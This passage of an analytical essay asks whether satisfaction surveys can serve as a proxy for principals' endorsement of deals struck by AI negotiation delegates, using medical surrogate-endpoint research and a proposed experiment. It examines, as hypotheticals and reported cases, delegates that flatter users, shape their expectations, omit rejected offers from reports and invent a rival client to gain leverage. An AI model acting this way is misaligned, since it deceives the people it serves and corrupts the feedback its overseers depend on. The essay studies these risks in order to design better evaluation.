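A developer could keep the survey out of training and use it only to monitor the delegate. That removes the strongest pressure on the scores, but the survey can still influence which version the developer releases, as user approval did with GPT-4o. Choosing among five versions does much less damage than training on thousands of scores, because it gives the developer fewer chances to find a version that scores well for the wrong reasons. The delegate may also flatter the user from the start. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the model without special instructions took the user's side on disputed questions 72 to 80 per cent of the time, whereas an even-handed model would have done so about half the time.

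A separate program could write Mara's summary of the deal from the contract and the messages exchanged with the publisher, without seeing the delegate's own account. Liang and colleagues use a similar separation when they simulate outcomes. A language model can make the forecast, but it should not see what the adviser told the customer, or the adviser could influence it. A separate report would show Mara the $2,200 offer and how quickly the publisher accepted, but not offers that nobody made. If rejected offers in the record lower a delegate's scores, training may teach it to stop asking for alternatives. And if the developer also rewards the reporting program for Mara's satisfaction, that program will have the same incentive to flatter her.

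The developer could also record Mara's expectations before the delegate can change them. Suppose she writes down $2,600, and later gives a score of 6 to a fee of $2,400, where the toy model predicts 3. A reviewer can then search what the delegate told her in between, find the claim that publishers are paying $2,000, and check it against a survey of illustrators' fees. If the claim was true, she learned something useful, and if it was false, the delegate inflated its own score. The record helps catch manipulation but doesn't prevent it, since Mara is just as pleased either way. A principal with no figure in mind also has nothing to record, and writing one down is extra work for people who delegated to save effort.

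Combining the survey with checks on the terms is the most promising safeguard, but it matters how they are combined. If the developer adds satisfaction to a score for the terms, a delegate can make up for a worse contract with a more flattering report. OpenAI described a similar problem when it said that the changes in its update, including the reward for user ratings, had together weakened its main reward. A minimum standard for the terms is safer because satisfaction can't make up for failing it. But if the minimum is a fee of $2,200, the delegate can settle for exactly that and flatter Mara about the rest.

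Simulated negotiations allow a more demanding check because the tester sets the publisher's limit and so knows how much was available. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a simulator that measures how agents bargain and uses those measurements, instead of satisfaction, as the reward. A developer could train the delegate's bargaining this way and keep the survey for things the simulator can't measure, such as how Mara feels about her editor. The developer should also report the two results separately, as *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) does by scoring simulated price negotiations on both a money measure and a subjective one. If satisfaction rises from one version to the next while the delegate's share of the simulated surplus falls, the developer has good reason to doubt the satisfaction reports. This comparison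 wouldn't reveal a deadline that makes Mara break her promise to a charity, unless someone had included the charity in the simulation.

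## Whether subjective value can stand in for endorsement, and how to test it

Suppose a developer keeps the survey out of training and has a separate program write an accurate summary of each deal. Mara's answers would then be an honest reaction to what happened. The developer would still need a reason to treat them as evidence that she endorses the contract. The best argument for doing so has four premises:

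1. Endorsement costs too much to collect for every deal.
2. Subjective value responds to what the principal cares about, including things that no payoff table lists.
3. Subjective value predicts conduct that endorsement would also produce, such as going back to the same counterpart.
4. Nothing common moves subjective value without also moving endorsement.

### The cost of asking

A principal might need an hour to reach a considered verdict. Hardly anyone would give that much time to a deal for a second-hand bicycle, so the claim that considered verdicts take too much time is true for single deals.

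The case for using subjective value as a stand-in is much weaker if the developer only wants to know how often principals endorse a particular delegate's deals. Suppose the delegate closes 10,000 deals a month. A three-minute survey of subjective value after each deal would take principals 500 hours. Asking a random sample of 400 principals for considered verdicts would take 400 hours, and it would measure endorsement directly, estimating the rate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

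People who agree to give up an hour to be part of a sample may be unusually pleased or unusually angry, and we learn nothing about Mara's contract from the sample unless she is in it. A proxy is therefore most useful for picking out individual deals that someone should look at again.

### What the feeling responds to

The lists behind the SVI showed that people react to more than the terms of a deal. A questionnaire may capture an editor's rudeness, which a payoff table leaves out. This is the best reason to take subjective value seriously as a proxy for endorsement, which also depends on things the principal never wrote down.

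But a score can reflect something without weighting it by its importance. The SVI weights every question equally and includes no questions about people outside the negotiation. A developer could correct the weights by asking Mara beforehand to divide 100 points among the fee, the schedule, the relationship and anything else she names. If she gave the relationship 50 points, a two-point drop in that part would lower her overall score by one point instead of half a point. However, answering the extra question takes some of the effort she meant to save by delegating, and she still can't react to something nobody has told her, whatever the weights.

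### People who stay with deals they would reject

Negotiators who feel good about a deal tend to go back to the same counterpart, and a principal who endorsed her deal would presumably do so too. But people also stay with deals they would reject on reflection. They may not know what else was on offer, or may find leaving too much trouble.

Suppose 90 per cent of principals who would endorse their deal go back to the same counterpart, and so do 70 per cent of the others, because finding someone new is a nuisance. If principals would endorse 70 per cent of all deals, then learning that Mara went back raises the probability that she endorses hers only from 70 to 75 per cent. In this example, going back correlates with endorsement at about .25. Suppose also that satisfaction correlates with going back at .4. One might hope to infer something about satisfaction and endorsement from these two figures,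 but for continuous measures with correlations a and b, the third correlation can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here that is −.79 to .99. Predicting the same conduct therefore gives almost no assurance that satisfaction and endorsement go together.

People sometimes go through with surgery they did not clearly want. Valentine, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery*, surveyed patients at four American hospitals who had undergone hip, knee or spine operations that they could have declined. Of the 640 who said which treatment they preferred, 142 would have preferred to avoid surgery or were not sure. The typical patient answered about five months after the operation, so some may have changed their minds because the operation disappointed them, while others had probably gone along with the surgeon.

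Someone who defends using subjective value in place of endorsement can reply that staying is stronger evidence of endorsement when leaving is easy. But if Mara could cancel for free and see the offers her delegate had turned down, the developer could just count cancellations and would need the questionnaire less.

### Causes that move one and not the other

The claim that no common factor changes subjective value without also changing endorsement has the least support of the four. A low expectation, a timely reminder of her limit or a flattering report can each make a principal more satisfied without giving her a better reason to endorse the deal. The argument also depends on no common factor changing endorsement without changing subjective value, but a lie that the principal never discovers can do that.

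The premise does not have to be true in every case. If two versions of a delegate send principals the same kind of report, chance should spread the principals who expected too much or too little evenly between them, so those expectations make the scores noisier without favouring either version. This no longer holds if one version starts to influence expectations or write more pleasing reports, and a developer that compares versions by their scores may not notice the change.

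### How much a score can tell

Even in the favourable case, a score may say little about a single deal. Suppose, for illustration, that principals would endorse 70 per cent of a delegate's deals. Of those who would endorse their deal, 85 per cent report high satisfaction, and so do 60 per cent of those who would not. Out of 1,000 deals, the numbers are:

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
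| Would endorse | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| Would not endorse | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| All | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

A high score raises the probability of endorsement from 70 per cent to 77 per cent (595/775), while a low score reduces it from 70 per cent to 47 per cent (105/225). A low score therefore moves the estimate more than a high score does, by 23 points rather than 7.

The rarer answer always moves the estimate further, because the possible rise and fall from the observer's initial 70 per cent must balance when each is weighted by its probability. A high score would therefore be more informative than a low one if fewer than half of principals gave high scores. Suppose 40 per cent of those who would endorse their deal gave a high score, compared with 15 per cent of the others. A high score would then raise the probability of endorsement to 86 per cent, and a low one would reduce it only to 62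 per cent. High scores could be this rare if customers were hard to please, or if the developer counted only the top mark as high.

Complaints are still a poor way to find all the bad deals. In the table, a developer who reviewed every low score would find 120 deals that principals would reject, but miss another 180 whose principals were satisfied. Almost half of the reviewed deals would be ones that principals endorsed despite being unhappy with them, like Owen's settlement over his mother's house.

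Satisfaction scores would also add little to a sample of considered verdicts. In this example, satisfaction and endorsement correlate at .27. The precision gained by adding everyone's scores to a sample-based estimate depends on the square of that correlation, about .075. Scores from all 10,000 principals would improve the estimate from 400 verdicts about as much as interviewing 30 more people.

### What medicine requires of a surrogate

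Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial would have to wait years for patients to die or recover. They would like to use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they can measure sooner or more cheaply. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard for surrogates. A variable qualifies only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

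To make the standard usable, Prentice required that the surrogate have some bearing on the outcome, and that the treatment tell researchers nothing more about the outcome once they know the surrogate. He wrote the condition for rates of death over time. For a yes-or-no outcome like endorsement, it becomes

P(endorses | score, delegate) = P(endorses | score)

If Mara and another principal have the same score, they should be equally likely to endorse their deals even if different delegates acted for them.

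A delegate can break this condition even when satisfaction and endorsement are correlated among its own principals. Suppose delegates A and B each serve 1,000 principals. Delegate A produces the figures in the previous example, while delegate B settles for somewhat worse terms and writes warmer reports.

| | Delegate A | Delegate B |
|---|---|---|
| Would endorse | 700 | 600 |
| High scores among them | 595 (85%) | 570 (95%) |
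| Would not endorse | 300 | 400 |
| High scores among them | 180 (60%) | 300 (75%) |
| All high scores | 775 | 870 |
| Endorsement among high scorers | 77% | 66% |
| Endorsement among low scorers | 47% | 23% |
| Correlation of score and endorsement | .27 | .29 |

Among B's principals, satisfied people endorse their deals more often, and the link is slightly stronger than among A's. Yet a developer who switched from A to B because of its higher scores would end up with 100 more deals in every 1,000 that principals would reject. Subjective value fails Prentice's condition here, because even among principals with high scores, the chance of endorsement still depends on which delegate they had.

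Medical researchers call this the surrogate paradox, and patients have died because of it. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a treatment can affect survival directly as well as through the surrogate. The surrogate can then predict who survives even if the treatment's effect on the surrogate does not predict its effect on survival.

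*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Applied to delegates, they require that people with higher scores endorse their deals at least as often as people with lower scores, that the new delegate does not lower scores, and that people with the same score endorse their deals at least as often under the new delegate as under the old. Delegate B meets the first two conditions but fails the third. A developer can check the first two with a single round of considered verdicts and routine surveys, but the third requires considered verdicts from the new delegate's principals, which the developer hoped to avoid collecting.

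When researchers lack the data, they can still ask how a surrogate might mislead them. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts three questions by VanderWeele, and a delegate could fail on any of them. The first is whether the treatment might harm the true outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. If a delegate bluffs in Mara's name and she never hears of it, the bluff harms endorsement without affecting her subjective value. The second is whether something else might explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together. People with modest wishes may enjoy and endorse almost any contract, so making a demanding person happier might not lead her to endorse hers. The third is whether the treatment might move the surrogate in the wrong people. Warm reports might please principals who care only about money, while doing nothing for those whose feelings about the editor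 would affect their verdict.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate works only for comparing particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, he wrote, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, satisfaction might work for comparing two delegates that differ only in how hard they bargain, but fail if they also write different reports. The difficulty grows when researchers validate a surrogate in one study and then measure only the surrogate in the next. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) examines this situation. A developer would face it after collecting considered verdicts once and relying on satisfaction scores for every later version of the delegate.

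Even when a delegate improves both satisfaction and endorsement for everyone, satisfaction could also mislead a developer about who should get it. Suppose an expensive model can serve only 100 of 200 principals. For half of the 200, it would raise satisfaction by two points and the chance of endorsement by one percentage point. For the other half, it would raise satisfaction by half a point and the chance of endorsement by ten percentage points. Giving the model to those whose satisfaction would rise most would produce one extra endorsed deal on average, while assigning it at random would produce 5.5. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows more generally that this can happen when there is not enough of a treatment for everyone.

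Few measures pass Prentice's test, and he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He cites a large prevention trial in which the treated group differed from the others in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criteria are also not straightforward to verify, and that the working condition matches Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary. The endpoints in the table are binary, but ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 are not. A developer might reasonably accept a proxy that falls somewhat short, since a bad illustration contract is less serious than a fatal drug, but it would still need to know how far short the proxy falls.

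### Measuring whether a choice was informed and fits the patient's values

Health researchers have also tried to measure informed choice, which is close to endorsement. They commonly call a choice informed if the patient knew the relevant facts, chose in line with her own values and acted on the choice. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews of such measures and found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice.

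One of the most common instruments, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, was developed for screening tests. It has eight questions about the facts and four about the patient's attitude to the test, and it records whether she took it. Her choice counts as informed if she knows the facts and either likes the test and takes it or dislikes it and declines. Critics quoted in the review object that the cut-off for "good" knowledge varies and that the measure leaves out deliberation. The Dutch study *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* used a version that adds deliberation as a fourth part.

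A developer could adapt this to delegation by testing whether Mara knows what she agreed to and what her delegate turned down, and then comparing the contract with what she says she values. The comparison with values is harder, and health researchers often skip it. Sprosen and colleagues describe a review of 86 trials, of which 60 measured knowledge and only 13 measured whether the choice fitted the patient's values. Valentine and colleagues used a simple version of the test. They counted a decision to operate as "informed, patient-centered" if the patient answered enough of five factual questions correctly and clearly preferred surgery. Sixty per cent of the patients met this standard.

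If good choices reliably made people satisfied, interventions that improve choices should also raise satisfaction. The most studied intervention is the decision aid, which sets out a patient's options and helps her work out what matters to her. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, the latest Cochrane review pooled 209 trials and found that decision aids raised knowledge by 12 points out of 100 and did not increase regret. In *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention*, 53 per cent of women who used an online aid made an informed decision about preventive drugs, compared with 6 per cent in the standard control group.

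The effects on satisfaction are less consistent. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* found higher satisfaction with decision making in only one of the four studies that measured it. *Shared decision-making and patient decision aids in knee osteoarthritis* found greater satisfaction in all nine studies that reported on it, and less regret in three of five. But sharing a decision also means more conversation with the doctor, which patients may enjoy whether or not it improves their choice. Valentine and colleagues cite earlier research that linked informed, patient-centred decisions to higher satisfaction and less regret.

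A trial of an AI-enabled decision aid, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, looks more encouraging. Treatment matched preference for 91.1 per cent of patients who used the aid and 76.0 per cent of those who received only education. Six to nine months later, the first group also had less regret (18.2 compared with 27.2). But their knees worked much better (average scores of 69.5 and 47), and they may have had less regret for that reason, whatever they thought of the decision.

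Satisfaction seems to improve with the quality of a choice in some settings and hardly at all in others. A developer needs to know how often people are satisfied with choices that fit their informed values and how often with choices that don't, and these comparisons between groups don't provide either figure. Satisfaction scales may also overstate the link because they include how well informed patients feel. In one item quoted by Sprosen and colleagues, the patient reports whether she is satisfied that she is "adequately informed", but she may not realise what she has missed.

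*Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of trials in which researchers explicitly helped patients work out their values, found that this help reduced choices at odds with those values by only four percentage points. This supports the defenders of first reactions, because if reflection changes few choices, it may also change few verdicts on deals. But patients usually hear about their options before they choose, whereas Mara has not yet learned about the offers her delegate turned down.

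### Doubts about validation by correlation

Curhan and colleagues validated the SVI in the usual way, by checking that its questions group together sensibly and that its scores correlate as expected with other variables. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, consider this method sound in principle, because a good measure should fit everything researchers know about its subject. But they think that in practice researchers avoid theory, looking at correlations and largely ignoring philosophical work on what they are measuring.

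The first of their two complaints is that a wide range of correlations can look plausible. Suppose two measures of well-being both correlate with money and relationships, one more strongly with money and the other more strongly with relationships. Both could pass as valid, and statistics alone can't show which is better. Someone who validated the SVI as a measure of endorsement would face the same difficulty. Either a moderate or a strong correlation with the fee would look reasonable, unless the researcher had a view about how much the fee should matter to principals.

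Alexandrova and Haybron also complain that designers can let statistics determine what a questionnaire contains. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, asks whether people feel "attentive" and "alert" but not whether they feel joy, sadness or anxiety, because its designers used factor analysis to cut down a long list of English mood words. The SVI is less vulnerable because its designers began by asking people what they valued. But the Spanish team's proposal to drop the part about the self is a good example of the problem, since it would improve the statistics by removing the question that comes closest to endorsement.

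Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess "normative validity", the extent to which a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. Endorsement matters because it gives the principal's own values authority over what someone does in her name. A questionnaire that doesn't measure what she knows, or how much each thing matters to her, therefore has low normative validity as a measure of endorsement.

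A developer could fairly answer that a proxy only has to predict its target, as long as the relationship between the two stays the same. But a new delegate can change the relationship between satisfaction and endorsement. A measure based on principals' reasons for endorsing a deal might hold up better when the delegate changes, but that also needs testing. At least on Prentice's account, a surrogate cannot be valid unconditionally. In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) discusses whether measures in general can be.

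The doubts also apply to considered verdicts. Researchers have to decide how much to tell the principal, how much time to give her and whether to accept values she may have adapted to poor options. They can draw on theories of endorsement to make these decisions, but they can't settle them with correlations. Researchers should therefore state and defend their choices before collecting any data.

### The missing study

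Project Deal randomly assigned stronger and weaker models to some people, but it surveyed participants before they learned how the markets differed. A study of whether subjective value can stand in for endorsement should randomise both the deal and how it is described to the principals, then ask them again later, once they have been given the full facts.

Researchers could recruit freelancers who do small jobs, such as drawing a logo, and commission real work from them for real pay. Each freelancer would write instructions for an AI delegate in her own words. The researchers would play the client, so they would know the client's limit, say $120, and could control the result. They would randomly assign each freelancer one of three deals:

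- $110 with one round of revisions;
- $80 with three rounds of revisions;
- $110 with one round of revisions, after the delegate invents a rival client.

The $80 deal is worse on both terms, so almost no principal should prefer it, however much she dislikes revisions. The deal involving the lie has good terms, but some principals would reject it once they knew how the delegate got them. The lie deceives nobody, because the researchers are the client.

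The researchers would also randomise which account of the negotiation each freelancer gets. Half would get a plain one that includes the offers the delegate turned down. The others would get a flattering one that praises their instructions, omits those offers and understates the going rate. With three deals and two accounts, there are six groups. At the end, the researchers would correct the false claim and pay everyone the full $120, without having announced this in advance.

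Before the negotiation, each freelancer would write down the fee she expects and divide 100 points among the things she cares about. As soon as she received the account, she would answer an adapted SVI. Its questions about the self would cover the delegate's conduct, and its questions about the other side would be worded to refer specifically to either the client or the client's software. A random fifth of participants would skip this survey. If their later verdicts differed from everyone else's, answering the SVI had probably influenced the verdicts, perhaps because people wanted to be consistent.

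Three weeks later, after finishing the job, she would receive the terms, the whole transcript, the rejected offers and the client's limit. By then she would have a much better idea of how much work a round of revisions takes her. The researchers would check that she understood the material. *A Community Jury on initiating weight management conversations in primary care* did this by giving jurors ten comprehension questions and counting five correct answers as adequate. Because the contract is short, the researchers could require more, such as eight. They should explain the material again to anyone who fails instead of excluding her, since exclusions could leave the groups with different kinds of people.

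Two days later, a researcher who did not know which group she was in would ask her whether it was right to make the deal in her name. She would not have to write down her reasons, because doing so can distort people's preferences. A week later, she would answer again, with the facts in a different order.

The researchers could analyse the verdicts with a logistic regression:

log odds of endorsement = a + b₁(outcome) + b₂(self) + b₃(process) + b₄(relationship) + c(deal) + d(account)

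The terms c and d represent how much the deal and the account, respectively, still predict endorsement among people with the same four scores. Both would be zero if the scores met Prentice's condition. The four scores should be kept separate because a flattering account might inflate the self score while leaving the relationship score informative, and an average would hide this. The process and relationship scores overlap so much that the researchers should also test each score alone.

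A non-significant result would not show that c and d are zero, so the researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate. If the two accounts truly produce equal endorsement rates close to 70 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,440 people per account to show with 80 per cent power that the rates are within five percentage points of each other. For a margin of ten points, they would need about 360 per account. These figures are approximate because the actual test would compare people with the same scores.

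### Results that would support or defeat the substitution

Using subjective value in place of endorsement would gain real support if the better deals raised both scores and verdicts, and if people with the same scores endorsed their deals at nearly the same rate in all six groups. Scores would also have to separate endorsed from rejected deals more sharply than in the example with 77 and 47 per cent, or they would be valid but of little use. Random error in the answers makes these results harder to get, because a noisy score leaves more differences in endorsement for the deal and the account to explain. The test is still fair, because a developer would be relying on the same noisy score.

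The Subjective Value Inventory (SVI) would fail as a stand-in for endorsement if the flattering account raised scores but left freelancers' verdicts on the deal unchanged or lowered them. It would also fail if freelancers whose delegate had lied gave high scores at first, then rejected the deal after reading the transcript. If the SVI passed only with the plain account, a developer could use it with plain accounts and would have good reason not to let its delegate write the accounts. If only one part of the SVI passed, the developer should use that part instead of the overall average.

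Suppose instead that the flattering account raised both scores and verdicts, even after full disclosure. The effect of the flattery may have lasted through the two days of reflection, since the account gave principals no good reason to think better of the deal. A supporter would still count the result as a success because the two measures moved together. To check, the researchers could tell some of these freelancers that the account was written to please them, then ask for their verdicts again. If their endorsement fell, the original procedure had not produced a considered verdict.

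Many freelancers might also change their answer when they see the facts in a different order. If so, the study would have found no stable endorsement for the SVI to predict, at least for small jobs, and a better questionnaire would not help.

A successful result would apply only to the kinds of delegate in the study. To support wider use, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with perhaps 20 delegates that bargain and report differently, and check whether delegates with higher average scores also have higher endorsement rates. A developer that later trained its delegate in a new way would still need some new verdicts, and the sample of 400 would be a good starting point.
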